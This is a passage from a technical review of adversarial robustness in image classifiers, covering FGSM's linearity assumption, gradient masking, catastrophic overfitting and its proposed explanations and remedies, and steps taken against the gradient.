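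(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

For c = 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, the distance is 0.25 when ν = 8 and approaches 0.5 as the curvature vanishes. But if the gradient has length 10, the distance is only 0.05 even with no curvature. The assumption that the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature is roughly true of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it.

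*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows, in an experiment on the learned features of trained models, that an estimate based only on curvature can miss much of the rise in loss. For perturbations of size 0.001, the first-order term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. The actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature-only estimate for all 10,240 combinations of model and image.

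The word "flat" is also confusing. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, call a loss flatter when its gradient is small, whereas CURE and LLR make the gradient vary less. A small gradient at the image is weak evidence of safety. Croce and Hein tested a network whose logits were so large that the gradient of its loss vanished for almost every pixel. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under their full ensemble of attacks. Its loss was nearly level at the images but rose within the budget, so γ must have been large.

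### How far the causal claim holds

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks robust by lowering curvature. The results for CURE support a weaker claim, that training for low curvature is one way to get much of the robustness. Under AutoAttack, CURE still trailed adversarial training by 5.5 points on Wide ResNets, though the two networks' training also differed in other ways.

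Both regularisers change more than flatness. By the bound above, lowering γ also limits the slope at images that the network classifies confidently. LLR is even harder to interpret because γ contains the loss at the perturbed input, so reducing γ lowers that loss wherever it exceeds the linear prediction, much as adversarial training does. A better-controlled test would compare networks with equal clean losses and slopes but different curvature.

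A version of LLR that penalised only γ and searched for δ with a single step shows why γ needs careful measurement. The trained network had a loss surface that looked smooth in a plot for one image, and its clean accuracy was 93.03%, but its accuracy under the strongest attack was only 1.60%. With two search steps, accuracy under attack was 44.50%. The one-step search probably missed the worst errors, because a network with small γ on most test images would hardly be so fragile.

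### Vision transformers and recent models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. 2026 research on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them through attention, has mostly measured other kinds of curvature.

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (*The Geometry of Robustness*, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on images and captions, to classify ImageNet photographs. The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was about half as great after adversarial fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not measure curvature with respect to the input, which could be high even when curvature with respect to the weights is low.

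*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) measures how sensitive a ResNet-50's gradient-based explanations are to small changes in the image, which is closer to the relevant quantity. It links this sensitivity to curvature in input space, which training can reduce without an explicit penalty. For its transformers, it instead tracks changes in the attention weights, which don't determine how the gradient of the loss changes.

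The kind of robustness a network is trained for also seems to matter. According to *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026), most of the adversarially trained models tested had straighter paths of internal representations, while models robust to image corruptions or shifts did not. A straight path doesn't ensure a nearly linear loss, since the softmax and logarithm can still make the loss curve. To test whether FGSM's assumption holds for a large robust transformer, researchers would have to measure γ on that model at the attack's ε, which takes one gradient at each clean image and a search of perhaps 50 steps.

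## When a step along the gradient lowers the loss

Qin and colleagues' networks trained on one-step or two-step attacks had linearisation errors of about 10, large enough for an ascent step to lower the loss instead of raising it. Single-step adversarial training minimises a network's loss after one gradient-sign step. The network can reach a low loss by becoming robust, so that no small change to the input raises its loss much. Its loss can also become so nonlinear that a single step no longer finds the harmful changes, although they still exist.

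### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs they had perturbed with FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% after an FGSM step with a budget of 2 to 16 levels out of 255. Accuracy was highest at a budget of 8, where the step must have corrected the network's answer on at least 12 of every 100 photographs. The loss almost certainly fell on most of those photographs.

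Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, and a single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label. When they trained and tested with a step towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the true label, the network classified 77.3% of clean photographs correctly and 72.0% to 73.4% of perturbed ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are harder to predict.

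### Gradient masking

Leaving the true label out of the attack removes the leak, but training can still leave the network with a misleading gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an Inception v3 network that had trained on steps towards the least likely class. Its error rate was 26.6% on perturbations of about 16 levels built from its own gradient, and 36.4% on perturbations built from an ordinary Inception v3. An attacker who can use a network's own gradient should do at least as well as one who borrows another network's, so the gradient must have been misleading, an effect called gradient masking.

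Tramèr and colleagues traced the masking to sharp curvature in the loss close to the data. To get past this curvature, they moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then computed the gradient and used the other half for the attack step. Adding the random move raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, compared with a rise from 69.6% to 80.0% on the ordinary network.

These attacks show that the gradient at the image poorly predicted the loss only a few levels away. They don't show directly that an ascent step lowers the true label's loss, because they descend the loss of a wrong label.

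### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, made single-step training competitive by starting each FGSM step from a random point inside the perturbation budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes to about 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. They also found that single-step training can cause what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which a moderately robust network loses nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks within an epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

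Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), followed one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so for most of training a single step had reached nearly as high a loss as PGD's many steps.

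Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied, since FGSM always goes to a corner of the allowed box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training doesn't need the variety.

Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Suppose the attacker starts at a uniformly random point in the box, takes a sign step of size α, and clips the result back into the box. With n input values, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

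√n × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and the step that Wong and colleagues recommended, α = 1.25ε, the perturbation has a root-mean-square ℓ2 length of about 0.89ε√n, compared with ε√n for FGSM. If ε is 8 levels, that is the same length as moving every pixel by about 7 levels. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7 levels, accuracy under an 8-level PGD attack was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with random starts. A step of 8 levels gave 36.35%. They stopped training early in all three cases.

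Shorter steps help because the linearisation error grows roughly with the square of the step's length, but the benefit is limited. Without early stopping, random starts raised the largest attack budget at which training worked from 6 levels to 9, and at 10 levels accuracy under attack was zero.

### How one filter can make a network nonlinear

To track how steady the gradient stayed within the budget as training went on, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the measure

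gradient alignment = average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where each entry of η is a random number between −ε and +ε. The alignment is 1 if the gradient always points the same way and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. In the ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which robustness collapsed.

To find out what causes the fall, they trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at ε = 10/255. It collapsed in the same way, and one of its filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours and so responds strongly to pixel-level noise. On a clean image, the filter's outputs were mostly negative and the ReLUs after it were off, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on.

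For a network with one filter, one ReLU per image patch, and output weights of equal size, the gradient alignment between two points is the number of patches active at both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active at each. Suppose 1% of patches are active on the clean image, 50% are active after the noise is added, and half of the original 1% stay active. The alignment is 0.005/√(0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.07.

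In the four-filter network, the alignment after the collapse was 0.08. Setting the Laplace-like filter to zero raised it to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require depth or a large excess of parameters. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for it.

Networks learn this nonlinearity during training. The ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a randomly initialised single-layer network has an alignment of at least 0.5 if it has enough filters and patches. This agrees with the theorems on random networks, in which one gradient step works.

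Low alignment alone doesn't show that an ascent step lowers the loss. Alignment compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point, not at the end of the attack step. The loss can also keep rising even after the gradient has turned by nearly 90°.

### GradAlign and other linearity penalties

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of (1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss. It penalises only changes in the gradient's direction, whereas CURE also penalises changes in its length. Unlike LLR, it doesn't need an iterative search. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM because it requires differentiating through a gradient. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting at budgets of up to 32 levels. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) later compared training methods at 16 levels in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via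 Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. Accuracy under PGD was 27.90% with GradAlign, 0.00% with random starts and 29.34% with ten-step PGD training.

GradAlign is good evidence that gradient misalignment matters, because penalising misalignment prevents the collapse, though not always. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs at 16 levels. Training settings may explain the different results. When Lin and colleagues combined GradAlign with stronger random noise, they could not find settings that worked at its original step size.

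According to *SORA*, the ELLE penalty described in the previous section stayed robust on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many fast methods collapse, but used substantially more computation or memory than the least demanding methods.

On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at budgets of 2 and 4 levels, so GradAlign had no collapse to prevent. At 6 levels, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with many random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

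### Counting the steps that lower the loss

Gradient alignment and accuracy are indirect evidence about ascent steps. Lin and colleagues instead counted the training images on which the step failed. They call an example abnormal if

L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

where η is the random start and δ is the gradient-sign step computed there. Because the comparison is with the random start, an abnormal example can still have a higher loss than the clean image. (*SORA* describes abnormal examples as having a lower loss than the clean image, which is a different condition.)

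The convexity argument in the first section implies that the logits are non-affine along the step for every abnormal example, provided the same network computed both losses. Batch normalisation can violate this condition slightly because, during training, it rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, which change when the images change.

Lin and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random starts, ε = 16/255, and a step of 1.25ε, or 20/255. A few abnormal examples appeared in the early epochs, while the network was still robust, and plots showed that the loss was more curved around them than around normal examples. When catastrophic overfitting began in epoch 9, the number of abnormal examples rose 19-fold. It peaked in epoch 10 at about 66 times its earlier level and stayed high until the end of training.

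The collapse looked even more sudden when measured at each training iteration. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly 0% within 18 iterations, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

The failures also became more severe. On abnormal examples, the average drop in loss was 17 times as large in epoch 9 as before the collapse, and 43 times as large in epoch 10. The squared change in the logits grew 13-fold and then about 62-fold. So the step still changed the network's output a lot, but in a direction that made the correct class more likely.

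### The feedback loop

Lin and colleagues propose that abnormal examples drive the collapse. A slightly distorted network produces a few of them. Training on these examples distorts the network further, so the next batches contain more, and within a few iterations the network is badly distorted. As evidence, they note that the logit changes grew one epoch earlier on abnormal examples than on normal ones.

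This timing is weak evidence that training on abnormal examples causes the distortion. These examples are defined as those on which the network already behaves badly, so we should expect them to show the distortion first even if training on them does no harm.

Lin and colleagues ran a better test by removing the abnormal examples from each training batch. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on abnormal examples therefore seems to speed up the collapse, but the network can become distorted without them. Lin and colleagues conclude that removing the examples does not make the network smoother, so new ones keep appearing.

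Their method, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), keeps the abnormal examples and adds a penalty with three parts: the share of abnormal examples in the batch, the average drop in their loss, and the amount by which their logits change more than those of normal examples. At 16 levels, AAER with random starts reached 23.87% accuracy under PGD. An epoch took 11.2 seconds, compared with 11.0 for plain single-step training and 36.1 for GradAlign.

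Lin and colleagues also tested the parts of their penalty separately and in pairs. Penalising the drop in loss, which is what makes an example abnormal, left robust accuracy at 0.00%, even when combined with penalising the share of abnormal examples. The logit penalty gave 9.77% alone and 23.29% when combined with the share. Limiting how much the output changes therefore prevented the collapse, and the drop in loss looks more like a symptom of the collapse than its cause.

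Abnormal examples also occur during multi-step adversarial training, where AAER didn't improve robustness. A few failed ascent steps don't necessarily mean a collapse will follow.

### Curvature along the step

*SORA* attributes the collapse to the fixed length of the training step. If every attack moves the image about the same distance, training can lower the loss at the end of the step while a region of high loss grows between the image and that endpoint. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting and supports the explanation by varying ε on a collapsed network. In the quadratic model from the first section, epsilon overfitting corresponds to strong negative curvature along the step.

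*SORA* measures the distortion with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient where the attack step starts and the gradient where it ends. Single-step training already computes the first gradient to make the attack and can get the second while updating the weights, so the measure is almost free. For a short step αv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) × (length of the part of Hv perpendicular to g)² / ‖g‖²

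PertAlign therefore detects changes in the gradient's direction. If the gradient shrinks without changing direction, PertAlign stays at 1, even though the loss is rising more slowly than predicted.

*SORA* chooses the size of its training step using a different quantity, the ratio r of the slope along the step at its end to the slope at its start. In the quadratic model, a step of length α raises the loss by αa(1 + r)/2, where a is the initial slope. The step lowers the loss only if r is below −1, meaning that the slope has reversed and become steeper than at the start. If r is below 1, the length that raises the loss most is α/(1 − r). In the earlier example with a = 2 and b = −100, a step of 0.01 reduces the slope from 2 to 1, so r is 0.5 and the length that raises the loss most is 0.02, as in the table there.

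The training method makes three changes to this formula. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at 2ε. It averages r over past batches and applies the result to the next batch, which avoids extra computation. It also draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the calculated length. At ε = 8/255, the step starts to shrink when r falls below about 0.68. This is cautious, because the exact formula's best step is shorter than the current one only when r is negative.

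The table shows results for a PreActResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. N-FGSM is single-step training with stronger random noise and no clipping to the budget.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
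| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The gap on PathMNIST is very large. The comparison uses one fixed configuration for each method across datasets, which could put methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. But the paper reports a search over the other methods' settings, which found none that worked well on PathMNIST without performing significantly worse on other datasets.

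On PathMNIST, removing the calculated step length cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixels only reduced it to 45.35%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the adaptive step. On CIFAR-10, the method used the longest allowed step almost throughout, so adapting to curvature can't explain much of its success there.

### A trigger hidden in the perturbation

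Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. According to Zhao and colleagues, FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak pattern for each class, and the network learns to recognise these patterns instead of learning to resist FGSM. This extends the idea of label leaking, in which the perturbation also reveals the correct label.

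If this is right, keeping the perturbations for a class different from one another should prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16 levels, final accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 0.00% to 21.00%. The penalty also worked on CIFAR-100, with a second architecture, and with another way of choosing the starting point.

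The result is hard to interpret because the penalty, as printed, depends on the signs of the gradient, which stay constant under almost any tiny change in the weights. The penalty's own gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and would not affect the training updates, so the benefit presumably depends on a detail of the implementation.

Zhao and colleagues' plots also don't fit well with the idea of a trigger for each class. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. They interpret the overlap as evidence of a separate pathway for adversarial inputs, and suggest that class patterns make up only a small part of each perturbation. A more direct test would be to add a perturbation computed for a cat to a picture of a dog. If the trigger explanation is right, a collapsed network should become more likely to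 classify the picture as a cat.

Zhao and colleagues also tried repairing collapsed networks with methods designed to remove backdoors. When they fine-tuned all the weights on clean images for one epoch and then continued single-step training, the final accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.75%. They warn that the collapse tends to return, though training with random starts stayed stable in all three runs for four of their five fine-tuning methods.

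Collapsed networks also contained weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse and gave 22.70% accuracy under the same attack, while an ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent it. The outliers could be the deep-network counterpart of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's Laplace-like filter, whose weights grew far larger than those of the other three filters. If so, this finding supports the curvature explanation as much as the backdoor one.

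### Drifting weights

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes the collapse as the weights moving in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. Because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, gradient steps do little to move the weights back.

To observe this, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved both the network and a running average of its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under attack throughout.

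Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones at twelve points around the collapse. Along each line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. On the lines to collapsed networks, accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

This shows that a robust network and a collapsed one can have similar training losses, but it doesn't rule out that collapsing lowers the training loss. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than the current weights, which could hide a drop in the current weights' loss from collapsing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network also doubled its accuracy under the training attack within an epoch, which probably lowered the training loss considerably.

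The explanation suggests resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops too far. Pan combined this with a training method that keeps the logits of clean and perturbed images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. Accuracy with resets under AutoAttack at 8 levels averaged 50.45% over four runs.

Resets don't fix plain FGSM training, however. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually moves the average along with the weights. If the weights move steadily towards collapse, the random drift in Pan's argument isn't enough to explain what happens in plain FGSM training. Curvature that weakens the training attack could cause this steady movement, and so could a learnable trigger.

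### What separates the explanations

The order of events suggests that curvature is the earliest sign of a collapse in robustness. In *SORA*'s run with plain FGSM, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the alignment measures. Pan found a longer warning period, with the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. In both cases, the gradient became a poor guide before the network lost its robustness, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that removing abnormal examples doesn't prevent the collapse.

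Interventions are more informative than timing, but several of them fit more than one explanation. Shorter steps prevent the collapse at moderate budgets, as the curvature explanation predicts, but they would also weaken a trigger. GradAlign directly targets the bending of the loss and usually works, which makes it the best evidence that nonlinearity is a cause and not just a symptom. The trigger explanation needs proof that collapsed networks use class information in the perturbation, and the overlap between classes counts against a strong version of it. The weight-drift explanation describes how the network moves through weight space, so it is compatible with either of the others. Pan's measurements show the loss of agreement between attack directions that the curvature explanation predicts.

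Pan also observed that the collapse affects images at different times. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became fragile at least 100 batches before the median image, and the correct class tended to have a small lead on these images. A second training run reproduced much of the order in which images became fragile (rank correlation 0.48). None of the three explanations clearly predicts this, though images with a small lead need the least distortion for an attack to succeed.

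After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% in Pan's experiment, even though ten-step PGD easily fooled the network. This is gradient masking again, and a multi-step attack can fail to detect it if the steps are few and short.

### Where training with FGSM stays stable

Training with FGSM is much more stable when the network starts out robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a robustly pretrained image model, a Swin transformer, for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. When they updated all the weights with plain FGSM, training was stable at budgets of 4 and 8 levels. The network's best accuracy under ten-step PGD was within a percentage point of what training with seven-step PGD achieved.

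They say in one place that the trouble starts at 12 levels and in another that it starts at 16. Their comparison uses the best accuracy during training, so a late collapse at 12 levels might hardly affect it. The gap to PGD training was 3.2 points at 12 levels and 10.0 points at 16.

Updating fewer weights made training more stable. Fine-tuning with adapters, small trainable layers inserted into the network, was stable up to 12 levels, and updating only the bias terms and the final layer was stable up to 16. Training the final layer alone never collapsed, even at 32 levels. But at that budget, it gave only about half the robust accuracy of PGD training. Zhao and Bagchi attribute this to a single long step being a weak attack.

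All three explanations predict this pattern. If the earlier layers can't change, no filter can turn into a noise amplifier, the network has little capacity to learn a trigger detector, and the weights have few directions in which to drift. GradAlign also made no difference at 8 levels. Accuracy under attack, averaged over the four fine-tuning methods, was 53.68% with or without it, while GradAlign took 51% longer. It may have made no difference because the gradients were already well aligned, but Zhao and Bagchi didn't measure this.

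We can't tell how much of the stability comes from the robust starting point. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at 8 levels, and it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD, but that network differs from the Swin transformer in both architecture and starting weights. Fine-tuning the Swin transformer with FGSM from non-robust weights would separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the architecture.

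## When a step against a gradient raises the loss, and when it fails to

In the quadratic model, an attacker whose ascent step lowers the loss would lower it further by taking the opposite step, because negative curvature adds to the decrease that the gradient predicts. The opposite step can raise the loss only if the loss curves or bends upwards somewhere along the way.

The effect of a step against a gradient also depends on which gradient the attacker negates. Yefet and colleagues match the sign to the label, which determines whether that label's loss rises or falls over a very short step. It doesn't determine the effect of a full-sized step, or how the true label's loss changes when the attacker follows the gradient of some other quantity.

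### The true label's loss with linear logits

With three or more classes, a step against a gradient can raise the true label's loss even when the logits are exactly linear, as the first section showed. The step length needed to raise the loss depends on the slope and the curvature.

In a simple example, a classifier has one input value x and three classes. The true class always has logit 0, and the two wrong classes have logits x and −x. The loss is log(1 + e^x + e^−x), which is lowest at x = 0 and symmetric around that point. At x = 0.1 the loss is 1.102 and its slope is 0.067, so a step along the gradient increases x and a step against it decreases x.

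| Length of step | Loss after ascent step | Loss after opposite step | Linear prediction, opposite step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.112 | 1.099 | 1.095 |
| 0.2 | 1.128 | 1.102 | 1.089 |
| 0.5 | 1.215 | 1.151 | 1.069 |
| 1 | 1.467 | 1.352 | 1.035 |

The opposite step lowers the loss by at most 0.003. At a length of 0.2 it leaves the loss unchanged, and at a length of 1 it raises the loss by 0.25, because the second wrong class gains as x falls.

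The network in this example is wrong from the start, since the first wrong class leads by 0.1. But an opposite step can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the true class's logit is raised to 2 and x starts at 0.5, the true class leads by 1.5 and the loss is 0.27. An opposite step of length 3 takes x to −2.5. The second wrong class then has a logit of 2.5, so the network predicts that class and the loss rises to 0.98.

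A step down the gradient can raise the loss more than an equally long step up it. Suppose the true class and wrong class A have logit 0 and wrong class B has logit −3. Each unit forwards raises A's logit by 1 and lowers B's by 3. The loss starts at 0.72 with a positive slope, so forwards is the ascent direction. Four units forwards raise the loss to 4.02, but four units backwards raise it to 9.00, because B's logit rises three times as fast backwards as A's does forwards.

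If the logits are linear, we can calculate a distance within which the opposite step must lower the loss. The curvature of the loss along the step is the variance of the rates at which the logits change, weighted by the class probabilities. If those rates span a range of w, their variance is at most w²/4. With an initial slope of a, any opposite step shorter than 8a/w² therefore lowers the loss. In the example from the table, a is 0.067 and w is 2, which gives a distance of 0.13, about two thirds of the actual break-even distance of 0.2.

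An opposite step can lower the loss only slightly on an image that the network already classifies confidently. If the loss is 0.01, it can fall by at most 0.01, but it can rise by much more.

Clipping can also make the two steps unequal. On MNIST, for example, a background pixel with value 0 can become brighter but not darker, so the ascent step and the opposite step may change different pixels after clipping.

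### Opposite steps on a collapsed network

*SORA* tests steps in both directions on a network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting at a training budget of 8/255. It plots accuracy under FGSM against ε, where a negative ε means a step in the opposite direction. Accuracy drops sharply near +2/255 and −6/255 but stays unexpectedly high near −2/255 and +6/255. So only the ascent step fools the network at a step size of 2/255, as the gradient predicts, but only the opposite step does at 6/255.

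The plot shows accuracy, not loss, and the network can start misclassifying an image even as the image's loss falls. But if an image's clean loss is below log 2 and the network misclassifies it at −6/255, the opposite step must have raised its loss. A collapsed network still classifies clean images well, so this probably applies to most of the errors at −6/255.

Constant negative curvature can explain the positive half of the plot, where the loss would rise to a peak and then fall, but not the errors at −6/255, because it would make every opposite step lower the loss. For those images, the loss has to bend upwards somewhere on the negative side. The logits may bend again there, or a second wrong class may take over, as in the three-class example. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

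The appendix of *SORA* gives exact figures for ascent steps on CIFAR-10. The table compares a collapsed PreActResNet-18 with one trained on ten-step PGD.

| Attack budget | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | PGD-trained network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% |
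| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% |

The PGD-trained network becomes steadily less accurate as the FGSM step gets longer. The collapsed network misclassifies at least 53% of the test images at a step of 3 levels but classifies those same images correctly at 5. Any of these images that it also classifies correctly before the step goes from right to wrong and back to right, which cannot happen if the logits are affine along the step.

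The peak in accuracy also appears in collapsed networks trained on other datasets. It moves towards longer steps with larger training budgets and is sharper with smaller ones. In plots for CIFAR-10, PathMNIST and a set of kidney-cell images, the loss along the FGSM direction has a bump near the clean image and flattens beyond it. Ordinarily trained networks also have distortions there, but without a consistent pattern. This is good evidence that the loss of a collapsed network often rises and then falls along an ascent step. The evidence about steps in the opposite direction is weaker, because the discussion of these additional models covers only ascent steps.

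### Class scores that change the same way in both directions

Networks that have not collapsed can also respond the same way whether a direction is added or subtracted. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, moved images along fixed directions and recorded the logit of one class at a time. On CIFAR-10, they found a direction that made the network classify images of other things as frogs, whether added or subtracted. Adding or subtracting another direction made it classify frogs as something else. In both cases, the frog logit was roughly symmetric about some point on the line. Moving away from that point on either side kept raising the logit in the first case and lowering it in the second.

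An affine logit can't behave like this, because a straight line is symmetric only if it is flat. In the three-class example, the loss was symmetric because two wrong classes gained in opposite directions. Here a single class's logit bends, so the symmetry doesn't require a second wrong class.

Jetley and colleagues found these directions from the curvature of the decision boundary. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images from other classes to the boundary. They then averaged the second-derivative matrices of the difference between the two competing logits, and took the directions in which this average showed the strongest curvature. Their method built on earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) showed that the boundaries of deep networks curve the same way along certain directions shared by many images.

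A curved boundary makes the sign of a sideways step unimportant. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit ahead of an image but curves toward the image on both sides, so that after a sideways step of v it is only 1 − v² ahead. A step of 1 to the left or right then reaches the boundary. If the boundary curved away from the image, neither step would reach it.

This is only indirect evidence about opposite steps. Jetley and colleagues used directions averaged over many images, whereas FGSM uses the gradient of one image's loss. The point of symmetry is also usually not the image itself. If the true class's logit peaks 1 unit behind the image, an opposite step raises the logit up to that peak, and the logit falls below its starting value only after 2 units. A short opposite step therefore still has the effect the gradient predicts.

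However, Jetley and colleagues also found that FGSM and other gradient-based attacks exploit largely the same directions. A full-sized FGSM step and its opposite therefore probably both contain components along directions where moving either way can lower the true class's score. They note that this symmetry doesn't necessarily hold on MNIST.

### Many short opposite steps

An attacker who recomputes the gradient often enough can move an image a long way against it without the network misclassifying the image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* to produce images that look badly damaged to a person but that the network still classifies correctly. Such images could, for instance, let an attacker pass as an authorised user of a face-recognition system.

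They applied 250 opposite sign steps to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the gradients of a normally trained Inception v3. With a total perturbation of less than 16 levels out of 255, the network still classified nearly all the images correctly. At 16 levels it classified all 1,000 correctly with high confidence. At 80 levels, where the original content is hard to recognise, it still classified about 81% correctly. Adding momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones, raised this to about 91%.

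Nie and colleagues ruled out a single long step, arguing that a linear approximation isn't usable over such distances. Their results fit that reasoning. When they kept the total at 80 levels and increased the number of steps from 50 to 400, the network classified more of the images correctly. The extra steps cut the maximum step length from 1.6 levels to 0.2, so each linear approximation had to hold over a much shorter distance.

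Even short steps against the gradient eventually fail on some images. The network classified one altered dog image as a "bib" at 55 levels and a "spider web" at 80. One likely reason is that the loss on a confidently classified image is already close to zero, so the gradient is tiny and the step can hardly lower the loss. The sign function still moves every pixel by the full amount.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jetley and colleagues, who found directions along which moving an image either forward or backward takes it out of its true class. But Jetley and colleagues moved images in a straight line, while Nie and colleagues could change direction after every step.

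An opposite step that lowers one network's loss on an image can raise another network's loss. Three other ImageNet networks recognised most of the mildly altered images, but their accuracy fell below 5% as the perturbation grew. The direction of the step may have mattered little, however, because 80 levels is almost a third of the pixel range, and random noise of that size might also have made the networks misclassify the images.

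### Lowering a wrong label's loss

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes the targeted gradient sign method, which takes one step against the sign of the gradient of a chosen wrong label's loss. A small step of this kind lowers the wrong label's loss, but it doesn't have to raise the true label's loss and can lower both losses.

Suppose the true class, the target and a third class have logits of 2, 0 and 2, and a targeted step changes them to 2.5, 1 and 1.

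| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True class's logit | 2 | 2.5 |
| Target's logit | 0 | 1 |
| Third class's logit | 2 | 1 |
| Target's loss | 2.759 | 1.869 |
| True label's loss | 0.759 | 0.369 |

Both losses fall because the third class loses probability to the other two. The step has lowered the loss it was meant to lower, but the network is now more confident in the right answer.

A shorter step would not help. If the logits change at a constant rate, the target's loss initially falls at a rate of 1.17 and the true label's loss at 0.67. This failure involves no curvature and begins immediately, whereas an opposite step fails only after a finite distance.

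Two losses computed from the same logits obey a simple relation:

true label's loss = target's loss + target's logit − true class's logit

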